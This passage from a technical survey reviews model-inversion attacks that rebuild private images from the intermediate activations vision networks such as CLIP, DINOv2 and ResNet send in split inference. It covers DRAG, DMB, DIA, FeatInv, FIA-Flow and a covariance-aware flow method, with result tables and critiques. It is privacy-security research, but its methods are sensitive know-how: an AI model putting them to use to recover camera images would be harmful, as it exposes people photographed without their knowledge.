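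The vector d is the smoothed direction that reduces the distance, n is the number of values in the code, and unit() scales a vector to length 1. Random noise of strength σ_t has a length of about r, so the replacement is about as long as the noise it replaces. Lei and colleagues set the guidance strength w to 0.2. With this setting, the component along d is about a quarter of the step's length, because random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to d. A larger w improves the match but makes the image less realistic, and the attack fails if w is too small.

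The last operation restores the noise level:

z_t = √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · z_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t/α_{t−1}) · ε

The new code keeps most of the change from the push. Each level needs more than one push because the distance is not a convex function of the image, and a single push does not bring the image close enough to the target.

### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Lei and colleagues tested DRAG on CLIP and DINOv2, whose frozen public versions serve as the first stage of many larger systems. They took ten images each from ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and MSCOCO (everyday scenes). The table compares the average LPIPS of DRAG, the deep image prior and GLASS over these 30 images.

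| Layer | CLIP: deep image prior | CLIP: GLASS | CLIP: DRAG | DINOv2: deep image prior | DINOv2: GLASS | DINOv2: DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.108 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 0.097 | 0.384 | 0.323 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.186 | 0.619 | 0.408 | 0.144 |

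DRAG performs best from layer 6 onwards, and its lead is very large at layers 9 and 12. The untrained prior does better at layers 0 and 3. The activations there already determine nearly every pixel, while DRAG can only return images that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can produce, so it probably loses some fine detail. The pattern is similar on a convolutional version of CLIP, where DRAG scored 0.22 at the last block and the deep image prior scored 0.34.

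Ten images per dataset are enough to establish a difference like 0.186 against 0.579, but too few to rank attacks that are a few hundredths apart.

GLASS had an advantage in this comparison because it used one GAN for the faces and another, trained on ImageNet, for the ImageNet pictures, while DRAG used the same version of Stable Diffusion for both. The two attacks were about equally good on faces, but GLASS still left obvious distortions in the ImageNet pictures at deep layers.

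Lei and colleagues also used DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, to measure similarity. At layer 12 of CLIP, DRAG's images scored 0.93, where 1 means identical, and no other search scored above 0.65. This measure is less informative when the target is DINOv2. At DINOv2's last layer, the deep image prior scored 0.89 even though its images were failures by LPIPS, perhaps because an image that matches DINOv2's activations also tends to match those of a related network.

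### Starting from a rough image

DRAG++ combines the search with a trained inverse. The inverse first produces a rough image, x_coarse. The attack then adds noise to it,

x_t = √α_t · x_coarse + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and runs DRAG from that point instead of from pure noise. Lei and colleagues chose t at 30% of the schedule, so 75 of the 250 noise levels remain. The noise covers the blurred details but leaves the rough layout, which the search would otherwise have to find for itself.

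The next table compares the three methods on CLIP. It gives LPIPS, followed by MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM computed at several resolutions.

| Layer | Trained inverse | DRAG | DRAG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 / 0.991 | 0.049 / 0.959 | 0.049 / 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.035 / 0.976 | 0.037 / 0.950 | 0.035 / 0.950 |
| 6 | 0.180 / 0.912 | 0.047 / 0.903 | 0.046 / 0.909 |
| 9 | 0.299 / 0.819 | 0.097 / 0.797 | 0.088 / 0.822 |
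| 12 | 0.362 / 0.744 | 0.186 / 0.674 | 0.169 / 0.726 |

Among DRAG, DRAG++ and the trained inverse, the trained inverse has the best structural agreement at layer 12 but the worst perceptual score, as expected of an averaged image. DRAG++ recovers most of the structure that DRAG loses there and slightly improves the perceptual score. The trained inverse still does far better at layer 12 than the earlier searches, with an LPIPS of 0.362 against 0.58 to 0.60 for GLASS and the two searches without a pretrained generator. At layer 0, it has the best result of any method.

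### When the prior has seen only bedrooms

To test how much the generator matters, Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on photographs of bedrooms and attacked the same images.

| Layer of CLIP | DRAG, Stable Diffusion | DRAG, bedroom model | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.078 |
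| 9 | 0.097 | 0.394 | 0.214 |
| 12 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.602 |

Lei and colleagues regard this as evidence that DRAG is robust, because it still beats the other searches at layer 12. But the bedroom model made DRAG's LPIPS score four times worse at layer 9 and more than twice as bad at layer 12, where even the trained inverse did better. From layer 6 onwards, DRAG's success evidently depends, as with GANs, on a generator that covers the kind of picture under attack, though Stable Diffusion covers many more kinds.

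DRAG and DRAG++ also reconstructed aerial photographs of land, although the inverse in DRAG++ was trained only on ImageNet. This is a milder test than the one with the bedroom model, since a general-purpose generator's training data probably included aerial photographs.

### Unknown token order

DRAG compares each token with the token at the same position in the observed activations. If the client shuffles the tokens before sending them, DRAG ends up comparing unrelated parts of the image. Shuffling has almost no downside for the client when the server only has to classify the image, because the class does not depend on the order in which the tokens arrive.

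The tokens still contain traces of their original positions. Lei and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess each token's position at layer 12 of CLIP, and then chose the most probable arrangement of all the tokens. The classifier was right for 21.4% of tokens, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing among the 196 positions. Its guesses were only 2.34 grid steps off on average.

This did not fully restore the attack. Both searches without a pretrained generator failed on shuffled tokens, while DRAG and GLASS produced worse images, some of which kept key features of the original. The low accuracy was a weakness of Lei and colleagues' classifier, because Leggio and colleagues later used a transformer to predict positions with high accuracy throughout a vision transformer. Lei and colleagues also tested a client that discards half of the tokens.

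### Searching for the starting noise

Before DRAG, *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented DMB, an attack that treats the whole diffusion model as a fixed function D that turns starting noise v into an image. DMB searches for the noise that leads to the target activations, rather than steering the individual denoising steps. GLASS searches for the input to a GAN in much the same way.

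The white-box version minimises

‖Φ(D(v̄)) − Φ₀‖² + TV(D(v̄)), where v̄ = (v − mean(v)) / std(v)

TV is total variation. The rescaling gives the noise a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the generator's training. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped greatly. Each round generates a complete image in 20 denoising steps and backpropagates through all of them. With 1,500 rounds, the attack runs the noise predictor 30,000 times per image, compared with 4,000 times in DRAG.

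The black-box version replaces the search with a trained network. The attacker submits 4,096 images to the client's layers and records the activations. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network, then learns to turn the activations into starting noise from which the unchanged generator produces the submitted image. The loss compares images, so the attacker needs gradients from the generator but not from the client's layers. After training, recovering each new image takes one pass through the U-Net and one run of the generator. Perera and colleagues point out that the activations influence generation only through the starting noise.

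Zhang and colleagues included two simpler methods for comparison. One adjusts pixels directly, and the other searches for a code to feed into the autoencoder's decoder, without diffusion. The table gives the SSIM for ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The white-box results are averages over 100 images, and the black-box results over 1,024.

| Layer | White-box: pixels | White-box: decoder only | White-box: DMB | Black-box: pixels | Black-box: decoder only | Black-box: DMB |
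|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The decoder accounts for much of the improvement over pixels, and the diffusion steps help most at layer 36. On a vision transformer, white-box DMB still reached 0.91 after the fifth block. It also partly recovered images from CLIP's final output, with an SSIM of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the decoder alone.

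Some caution is necessary with these numbers. The pixel search is a weak baseline because it minimises only the distance between activations, without even a total variation penalty. The paper's PSNR figures, which go above 40 decibels, are hard to compare with other work because the printed formula leaves out the squares. Perera and colleagues also rebuilt the two simpler black-box methods and tested them on five newer networks. The two methods performed almost equally, with an LPIPS on ConvNeXt of 0.648 for pixels and 0.654 for the decoder. The networks and layers were different, but this result casts some doubt on whether the decoder's advantage generalises.

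Zhang and colleagues could not use the public Stable Diffusion for their published results, so they used an internal model of similar design, trained on 385 million licensed pictures. They report that the public model performed as well or better in earlier experiments.

### Adding a text prompt

Stable Diffusion and similar models can generate a picture from a text description, so an attacker who knows something about the scene can include it in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet photographs with simple backgrounds, using the prompts "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" and "snow". They also added a loss term that keeps the starting noise close to a normal distribution.

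The prompts greatly improved the results at layers where the attack had otherwise failed. At layer 48 of ResNet-50, they raised the SSIM from 0.03 to 0.54 in the white-box version and from 0.03 to 0.50 in the black-box version. But two pictures of a blue sky are already quite similar, and Zhang and colleagues give no score for images generated from the prompt alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from information in the activations.

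A poor description does not improve the reconstruction. For a photograph of a yellow pickup truck, a prompt describing the truck and the road led the generator to produce a truck with the wrong shape, texture and position, and the result was no better than without a prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several candidate descriptions try them all and keep the best result. Without the original image, the attacker would have to judge the results by eye or by how close their activations are to the target activations.

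Consecutive frames from a camera are similar, which gives the attack another source of information. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed four frames, taken half a second apart, in a joint search that penalised differences between their starting noises. Across ten video clips, this raised the white-box SSIM by 0.39 on average.

A similar method works on face recognition templates. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes DiffMI, an attack by Wang and colleagues (2025) that uses a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits. The attacker generates images from 1,000 random starting noises and keeps the roughly 10% that pass a test for normally distributed noise and show a clearly detectable face. The attacker then picks the three whose faces best match the template and refines them for up to 100 rounds. The refinement may move the noise vector a distance of at most 35, about 8% of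 its typical length, which keeps the result close to a face the model can generate well.

### Close matches that look wrong

A diffusion prior does not guarantee a realistic picture. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of guidance as DRAG to study what networks represent. They aimed to match the activations as precisely as possible, whether or not the image resembled the original. They inverted the outputs of a convolutional CLIP encoder for 200 photographs, half from MSCOCO and half from ImageNet.

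The generated images' activations matched the target very closely. In one set of runs, the average squared distance to the target was 0.06 for the MSCOCO photographs, while the nearest other photograph in the whole collection was at 1.30. Three graduate students then rated how similar the generated images were to the originals, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar), and the average was only about 2.5. The main objects were recognisable in roughly 90% of cases, but many images had unnatural features, such as a wolf with misplaced body parts.

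Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such images partly reveal flaws in CLIP, which may not be very sensitive to anatomy. Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier searches from fc8 also produced distorted images whose activations closely matched the target.

Shirahama and colleagues also compared their method with RCDM, a diffusion model trained to generate images from the activations of a standard ResNet-50. RCDM's images were plausible, but their average squared distance to the target was 277, compared with 8.6 for the guided images and 71 for the nearest real photograph. Unlike a trained generator such as RCDM, guidance checks its output against the target in every round. The students rated the guided images higher because those images tended to keep details that RCDM lost, such as the red parts of a tarantula's legs.

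### Time and access

All this checking is slow. DRAG took about 33 minutes per image on each of the three networks. Each round takes about half a second, about 25 times as long as a round of the total variation search, because the gradient passes through the noise predictor and the decoder as well as the client's layers. GLASS took 97 minutes with its ImageNet generator. Shirahama and colleagues' method took almost two and a half hours. It spends 5,000 rounds on the first five noise levels alone, because those levels fix the layout of the picture.

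Ren, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Your Features Reveal* that the thousands of rounds per image make such attacks too slow for real-time use and easy to detect from the number of queries. They are right about speed, at least for video, but counting queries would not detect a white-box attacker, who runs a private copy of the client's layers and never queries the device.

The other limitation is that the attacker needs access to the weights. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026), which attacks large models that process both images and text, argues that DRAG is restricted to small models because it needs white-box access. This objection is weaker for large systems that use a public encoder such as CLIP. If the encoder is private or modified, the attacker needs a black-box method such as the second version of DMB.

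## Diffusion and flow models trained on pairs of activations and images

A black-box attacker with the same type of camera as the victim can run a public photograph collection through the camera's network layers once and record the activations. A model trained on these pairs of activations and photographs then inverts the activations of new pictures, including those from other people's cameras.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder was already trained on pairs of activations and images, but it blurs details that the activations don't determine. The black-box version of DMB produces sharp images, but uses the activations only to choose the generator's starting noise. Since 2024, several groups have trained diffusion and flow models directly on activation-image pairs.

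### DIA: giving the noise predictor the activations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DIA*, trained a diffusion model from scratch. An ordinary noise predictor receives a noisy image x_t and the noise level t. Theirs also receives the activations y of the clean image, and training minimises

‖f(x_t, y, t) − ε‖²

where ε is the noise in x_t. The attack starts from pure noise and removes it in 1,000 steps, with the same activations as an input at every step. Unlike DRAG, it needs no gradient from the device's layers. Each attack took less than a minute.

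The difficult part was feeding the activations into the noise predictor, a U-Net that first shrinks its input and then enlarges it again. When Chen and colleagues stacked the activations on top of the noisy image, the reconstructions had obvious artefacts. They suspect that the influence of the activations fades on the way through the network, especially in the enlarging half. They therefore added a second network that processes only the activations and has the same sequence of shrinking and enlarging layers. Each of its layers passes its output to the matching layer of the U-Net.

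Cross-attention, the usual way of feeding a text prompt into an image generator, did much worse than the companion network. At the first layer group of ResNet-18, SSIM was 0.15 with cross-attention and 0.90 with the companion network.

The next table uses SSIM to compare DIA with He and colleagues' black-box decoder on 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. For the last column, Chen and colleagues trained DIA on Tiny-ImageNet after removing 35 categories that might overlap with CIFAR-10.

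| Layer | Decoder | DIA | DIA, other training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, convolution 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Small CNN, convolution 6 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-18, layer group 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, layer group 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer, block 3 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer, block 9 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At the fourth convolution of the small CNN, DIA also raised PSNR from 23.4 to 31.8 decibels, which means its squared error was about a seventh of the decoder's. This is surprising because a perfectly trained squared-error decoder has the lowest possible pixel error, so no method that draws samples can beat it. At least 85% of the decoder's error therefore came from the decoder itself and not from information missing in the activations. A blurry result from a small decoder can make a layer look much safer than it is.

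The transformer's activations consist of 64 patch tokens with 192 numbers each. That is 12,288 numbers for an image that has only 3,072, which may be one reason so much of the picture survives. The transformer results are also somewhat erratic. At block 6, DIA had a PSNR of 27.8 decibels when it trained on the classifier's own images and 38.6 when it trained on different ones, although the different images should have been harder.

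### FeatInv: an image with the same activations

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a pretrained generator, MiniSD, and keeps its weights fixed. MiniSD is a version of Stable Diffusion for 256-by-256-pixel images. The activations enter through a ControlNet, an add-on made of trainable copies of the generator's blocks. The copies process the activations, and the ControlNet adds their outputs to those of the original blocks. The layers connecting the copies to the original blocks have weights that start at zero, so the ControlNet has no effect on the generator when training begins.

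Neukirch and colleagues inverted the last grid of activations, which the classifier then averages into a single vector. In ResNet-50, this grid has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers each. Interpolation enlarges it to 32 by 32 cells, and a small convolutional network converts the result to the generator's input format. For each classifier, training made three passes through ImageNet and took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors.

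FeatInv is a tool for studying classifiers, not an attack. Its stated aim is a realistic image whose activations match the target, whether or not it is a precise copy of the original. Yet the training loss does not compare activations at all. It is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the original photographs. In theory this is enough, since a model that sampled perfectly from the images with the given activations would return nothing but pre-images. Tests on 10,000 photographs show how close it came:

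| Classifier | Cosine similarity of activations | Same top label as the original | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the two sets of activations point in exactly the same direction, so these images are rather loose matches. The label figures are better but still weak evidence of inversion, because a matching label can mean just that the model has drawn the right kind of object. Neukirch and colleagues also had MiniSD draw pictures from only a text prompt naming the class. ResNet-50 gave the right label to 68% of those pictures, compared with 63% of the pictures made from its own activations. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first uses the class in the prompt as the correct answer and the second uses the classifier's label for the original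 image.

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals in layout, colours and fine detail. Those from ResNet-50 usually had the right composition but often the wrong colours and textures. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the grid into one vector before reconstructing the images, the label match for ConvNeXt fell from 76% to 18%. Much of the information the model uses is therefore in the spatial arrangement of the activations.

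### Flow matching with one pixel

Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced a different way to train a generator. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, developed the straight-line version that the next two attacks use. Training picks a starting point z₀, such as random noise, and an image z₁, and connects them with a straight line:

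z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

As t rises from 0 to 1, the point z_t moves from the start to the image with the constant velocity z₁ − z₀. A network v receives only z_t and t and learns to predict that velocity by minimising

‖v(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

To generate an image, one picks a new starting point and follows the predicted velocity v in K small steps, adding v/K at each step.

Suppose an image consists of a single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. From a starting point of 0.7, half of the training lines lead to 0, with a velocity of −0.7, and half lead to 1, with a velocity of 0.3. The squared error makes the network predict the average velocity, −0.2, so the point at first moves down towards a grey of 0.5.

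At t = 0.375 the pixel has reached 0.625. The highest line that leads to 0, which starts at 1, has also come down to 0.625. After that, the pixel lies above every line to 0, so only lines to 1 pass through its position. The predicted velocity jumps to 0.6, and the pixel arrives at exactly 1. By the same reasoning, every start above 0.5 ends at 1 and every start below 0.5 ends at 0. These are the two values that real images have, so no pixel ends at grey.

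The result depends on the number of steps. A single step from 0.7 gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, the same grey that a squared-error decoder would return. Two half-steps are enough to reach 1 instead. The first gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, where the velocity is 0.8, and the second gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

The starting points also need some spread. If all the lines began at 0.5, their average velocity there would be zero, so the pixel would not move towards either value.

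Liu and colleagues also proposed reflow, which trains a second network on the start and end points that the first one produced. In the example, the second network would learn to go directly from 0.7 to 1 with a velocity of 0.3, so a single step would be exact. Diffusion models fit into the same framework, but Lipman and colleagues found that diffusion paths curve and can overshoot the final image, while straight paths make sampling faster.

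Producing sharp images reduces pixel accuracy. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing at random has twice the expected squared error of predicting grey. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) explain in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* that the same factor holds for images. A method that samples from all the images that fit has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average image, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. Their method, for restoring damaged photographs, reduces the extra error by predicting the average image first and starting the flow from there, with a little noise added.

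### FIA-Flow: alignment and one corrective step

FIA-Flow, a black-box attack by Ren and colleagues, also begins with a prediction. It works on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder and uses two networks.

To align the activations with the autoencoder, the first network rearranges them into a finer grid and passes them through a U-Net, which outputs a code z_s. Training brings z_s close to the photograph's true code z_x, and the decoded picture close to the photograph, pixel by pixel. As with any decoder of this kind, the picture is blurry.

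The second network is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that learns the velocity along the straight line from z_s to z_x. The attack takes one step,

ẑ = z_s + v(z_s, 0)

and decodes ẑ into the final image. No random noise is involved, so the same activations always lead to the same picture.

If z_s is close to the average of the codes that fit, the average velocity from it is close to zero, so a single step trained only with the flow loss should leave the blur in place, as with the grey pixel. Ren and colleagues argue that one step is enough because z_s already lies near the target, which makes the velocity simple to learn. A more likely reason is a second loss, which trains the single step to produce a sharp picture by comparing the finished one-step image with the photograph using LPIPS and absolute pixel differences. A result from Perera and colleagues supports this explanation. Their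 flow has no such loss, and after one step on ConvNeXt its LPIPS is 0.421, compared with 0.201 for FIA-Flow.

Ren and colleagues trained both networks on 4,096 ImageNet photographs, less than 0.32% of the collection, and adjusted Stable Diffusion by training only a small set of added weights. They compared the attack with white-box searches, including Liang and colleagues' self-guided deep image prior. The table gives LPIPS, then the percentage of 1,000 reconstructions that a ResNet-50 assigned the original photograph's correct label.

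| Network and layer | Deep image prior | Self-guided version | FIA-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolution | 0.585 / 16.1 | 0.778 / 1.2 | 0.405 / 28.8 |
| ResNet-50, first stage | 0.236 / 61.0 | 0.193 / 65.2 | 0.100 / 71.3 |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 0.711 / 27.3 | 0.777 / 8.1 | 0.397 / 36.8 |
| Swin-B, early layer | 0.313 / 61.7 | 0.191 / 68.5 | 0.159 / 70.6 |
| YOLO11n (object detector) | 0.572 / 14.6 | 0.582 / 12.1 | 0.437 / 23.6 |
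| DINOv2-B, last block | 0.833 / 1.3 | 0.741 / 17.7 | 0.411 / 42.8 |

FIA-Flow has the best result in every row, although the searches use the weights and FIA-Flow does not. The table may understate its lead in labels on ResNet-50's last stage, because the network used to label the reconstructed images was also a ResNet-50. An image that matches a network's activations tends to get the same label from that network as the original, no matter what it looks like. This probably explains the deep image prior's 27.3%, since its images from that layer were very far from the originals.

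The comparison leaves out DRAG, however, which reached an LPIPS of 0.144 at DINOv2's last layer in Lei and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different images, but the gap between 0.144 and 0.411 is wide enough to suggest that a diffusion search with access to the weights still recovers considerably more from deep layers. The search takes about half an hour per image.

FIA-Flow also worked on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes that it was not trained on. Its LPIPS was 0.115, compared with 0.284 for the self-guided search. An object detector's results on the reconstructions matched its results on the originals 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the search.

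### How few pairs are enough

Ren and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-50's last stage with smaller training sets:

| Training pairs | PSNR (dB) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.3 | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 20.0 | 27.7% |
| 256 | 19.5 | 31.1% |
| 128 | 19.0 | 27.7% |

With 128 pairs, FIA-Flow matched the accuracy that the deep image prior reached with full access to the weights. An attacker who submitted one photograph per second would have 128 pairs in about two minutes. DIA used 40,000 pairs, and Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders on more than a million photographs.

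Accuracy does not fall steadily as the training set shrinks. With 1,000 test images, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the dip at 1,024 pairs could be chance. The advantage of 4,096 pairs over the smaller sets is probably real.

Ren and colleagues credit the alignment network, whose output already has the layout of the autoencoder's codes. The pretrained generator must also contribute a great deal, because Stable Diffusion has already learned what photographs look like and the pairs only have to teach the attack how activations correspond to codes. The generator's prior training also limits what the 27.7% means, since a correct label requires only a recognisable object of the right class. Even so, nearly three quarters of the images received a wrong label.

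Ren and colleagues had a language model describe each original and its reconstruction, then judge whether both descriptions named the same main object. Increasing the number of steps from one to five raised the share of matches from 18% to 37% but lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.6 decibels. When they replaced the flow with an ordinary diffusion process, label accuracy dropped to between 4% and 5%. They conclude that diffusion, which is designed to produce varied images, is ill suited to recovering a specific one. DIA's results are evidence against such a general conclusion, because DIA uses the activations at every diffusion step and its reconstructions are often very accurate.

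### Predicting the uncertainty as well as the image

FIA-Flow uses the activations only to compute its starting point. Because there is only one starting point, the method cannot show that several images would fit the activations. Perera and colleagues changed both the single starting point and the use of activations only at the start.

Their first network predicts a normal distribution of codes. The centre μ is the average code of the images with these activations, which a network learns through squared error, as before. The spread takes more work. What the activations leave uncertain varies from picture to picture and from place to place, and errors at neighbouring positions tend to occur together. If the exact course of an edge is unclear, for example, all the values along it shift jointly, and independent noise at each position would break the edge up. Perera and colleagues therefore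 draw the starting point as

z₀ = μ + Aε

where ε is a list of independent random numbers and the matrix A determines how large the deviations are and which ones go together. The covariance of the starting points is then AAᵀ.

With 16,384 numbers in a code, a full matrix of this kind would have about 134 million entries to predict for every image. Perera and colleagues allow an entry to differ from zero only if the two values belong to the same position or lie close together, within a window of 5 by 5 positions. That leaves fewer than a million entries. Training holds μ fixed and minimises

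½ ‖A⁻¹r‖² + Σ log A_kk

where r is the difference between the true code and μ. The first term grows if the predicted spread is too small for the errors that occur, and the second grows if the spread is too large. For a single number with an error of 0.3 and a predicted spread of a, the loss is ½(0.3/a)² + log a, which is lowest at a = 0.3.

The second network is the flow, and its velocity depends on the activations. Suppose two different sets of activations, one from a bright pixel and one from a dark pixel, can both lead to a starting value of 0.6. A velocity that depends only on position and time has to average the two directions. With the activations as a further input, the flow can move the bright pixel's value up and the dark pixel's value down. Without them, flow matching guarantees only that the outputs taken together will look like real images, not that each output fits its own activations.

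Perera and colleagues built this network from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well. At several resolutions, they replace each number u inside it with

u + γu + β

and compute γ and β from the activations at the corresponding place in the picture. Both start at zero, so training begins with the pretrained model intact. A text prompt would not do here, because it affects every position in the same way. The flow network also receives a map of the predicted spread, which indicates how much noise the starting point contains at each position.

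Perera and colleagues then changed one component at a time and measured the effect on ConvNeXt. In the table, distance is the cosine distance between the activations of the reconstruction and the target, so lower is closer. Segmentation measures how well the object outlines a model draws on the reconstructions match those it draws on the original photographs.

| Variant | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Distance | Segmentation |
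|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from pure noise | 19.80 | 0.197 | 5.14 | 0.060 | 61.4% |
| Start from the mean alone | 21.24 | 0.262 | 11.74 | 0.085 | 44.4% |
| Mean plus one fixed noise level | 20.87 | 0.175 | 4.46 | 0.055 | 63.2% |
| Predicted spread, no correlations | 20.81 | 0.176 | 4.50 | 0.055 | 63.4% |
| Velocity without activations | 20.42 | 0.212 | 5.89 | 0.070 | 56.7% |
| Activations through a ControlNet | 20.73 | 0.179 | 4.55 | 0.056 | 63.9% |
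| Full method | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 | 65.9% |

Adding noise to the mean and conditioning the velocity on the activations matter most. Starting from the mean alone gives poor images, for the reason the one-pixel example suggests. The predicted covariance contributes much less. A separate spread for each value is no better than one fixed noise level, and adding the correlations improves LPIPS only from 0.176 to 0.171, so an attacker could leave out the predicted covariance and lose very little.

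### Five networks in one comparison

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because each group chose different classifiers, layers and training sets. Perera and colleagues therefore retrained the competing methods in one setting, with 68,410 ImageNet photographs of 512 by 512 pixels for training and 4,474 for testing. They also fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion for FIA-Flow, which improved FIA-Flow's results on every network.

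Of the five networks, ConvNeXt and Swin are classifiers. DINOv3 was trained on images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE (Perception Encoder) were trained on images with captions. The plain decoder in the table, the simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two baselines, outputs pixels directly. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, followed by LPIPS.

| Method | ConvNeXt | Swin | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
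| Plain decoder | 20.85 / 0.648 | 21.23 / 0.638 | 20.02 / 0.678 | 19.15 / 0.674 | 21.13 / 0.637 |
| FeatInv | 15.17 / 0.346 | 16.13 / 0.301 | 15.75 / 0.375 | 14.50 / 0.391 | 16.16 / 0.306 |
| FIA-Flow, 1 step | 21.86 / 0.201 | 22.41 / 0.181 | 21.35 / 0.218 | 21.01 / 0.213 | 22.75 / 0.176 |
| FIA-Flow, 5 evaluations | 21.20 / 0.186 | 21.72 / 0.168 | 20.85 / 0.207 | 20.46 / 0.199 | 22.08 / 0.163 |
| Perera and colleagues, 20 evaluations | 20.78 / 0.171 | 21.27 / 0.159 | 20.57 / 0.193 | 20.20 / 0.197 | 21.81 / 0.154 |

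Perera and colleagues' method has the lowest LPIPS on all five networks, even though FIA-Flow is trained on LPIPS and theirs is not. FIA-Flow has a higher PSNR, by about one decibel in its one-step form. Ohayon and colleagues describe this tradeoff between sharpness and pixel accuracy.

The size of the lead depends on which version of FIA-Flow is compared. FIA-Flow uses one step by default, but five evaluations of its network give better images, and against that version the difference on SigLIP 2 is only 0.197 to 0.199. Both flow methods improve on a plain decoder by far more than they differ from each other.

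FeatInv was not designed to copy the original image, so its low PSNR is unsurprising. On every network, it had the highest score on MUSIQ, which rates an image's quality without comparing it to the original. Its images are attractive but differ more from the originals than those of the two flow methods.

Unlike a search, these trained models do not compare their output with the target activations during an attack. This does little harm on ConvNeXt, where the reconstructions' activations are at a cosine distance of only 0.052 from the target. On Swin the distance is 0.591 for Perera and colleagues' method and at least 0.566 for every other, although the images are among the best in the comparison. Perhaps Swin's activations depend on fine details that a viewer would not notice. A search starting from one of these images could try to correct such mismatches, much as DRAG++ improves a rough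 first image, but it would need the classifier's weights.

### Fewer steps

Perera and colleagues' flow needs several steps, though ten evaluations of the network work nearly as well as twenty. With only one evaluation, it returns roughly the average code, which gives a blurry image. To reduce the number of steps, they used reflow, training a second flow network on starting points and the codes the first produced from them. This lowered the one-step LPIPS on ConvNeXt from 0.421 to 0.184, which is better than FIA-Flow's 0.201.

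Reflow roughly doubles the training time, from 56 to 111 hours on an A100 graphics processor. FIA-Flow took 103 hours in the same setting. An attacker who has to keep up with a video stream might accept the longer training, because it is needed only once for each network and layer.

The method assumes that the activations form a grid with the same layout as the image, so that the activations in one corner correspond to that corner of the picture. This holds for the convolutional networks and transformers in the comparison, but it would not hold for the fully connected layers of older classifiers. All the tests used ImageNet photographs, and Perera and colleagues leave specialised images, such as medical scans, to future work.

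### Inversion as a service

Perera and colleagues argue that inversion is a capability that can be an attack or a service, depending on the user, and they do not present their method mainly as an attack. In one of their examples, a server detects objects from a camera's activations and raises an alert. If a person then wants to see the scene, inversion could supply the picture, which the server does not have.

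Their other example concerns software. The activations suit the task the network on the device was trained for, so a new task would normally require a different network on the device. If the server can recover the image, it can run any existing vision model on it without changing the device.

They tested the second idea with models that had never processed activations from the five networks. CLIP assigned the same label to the reconstruction and the original in 79% to 81% of cases, compared with 19% to 24% for the plain decoder. The segmentation score was between 64% and 69%. That may be enough for counting cars or sorting scenes, where an occasional error does little damage.

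A recovered picture is a weaker basis for checking an alert, because a guard can't tell which details of a face or number plate the generator added. Comparing several pictures generated from the same activations would expose some of those details. The service also conflicts with the usual reason for trusting split inference, because an operator who can recover pictures for a legitimate alert can recover all the others the same way, and the people in front of the camera couldn't tell.

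## How depth, training and architecture affect what can be recovered

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. For an image of this size, the first of ResNet-50's four stages outputs 802,816 numbers and the last outputs 100,352. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 150,528 numbers in its patch tokens after every block, the same as the image. A classifier with 1,000 classes outputs 1,000 scores at the end.

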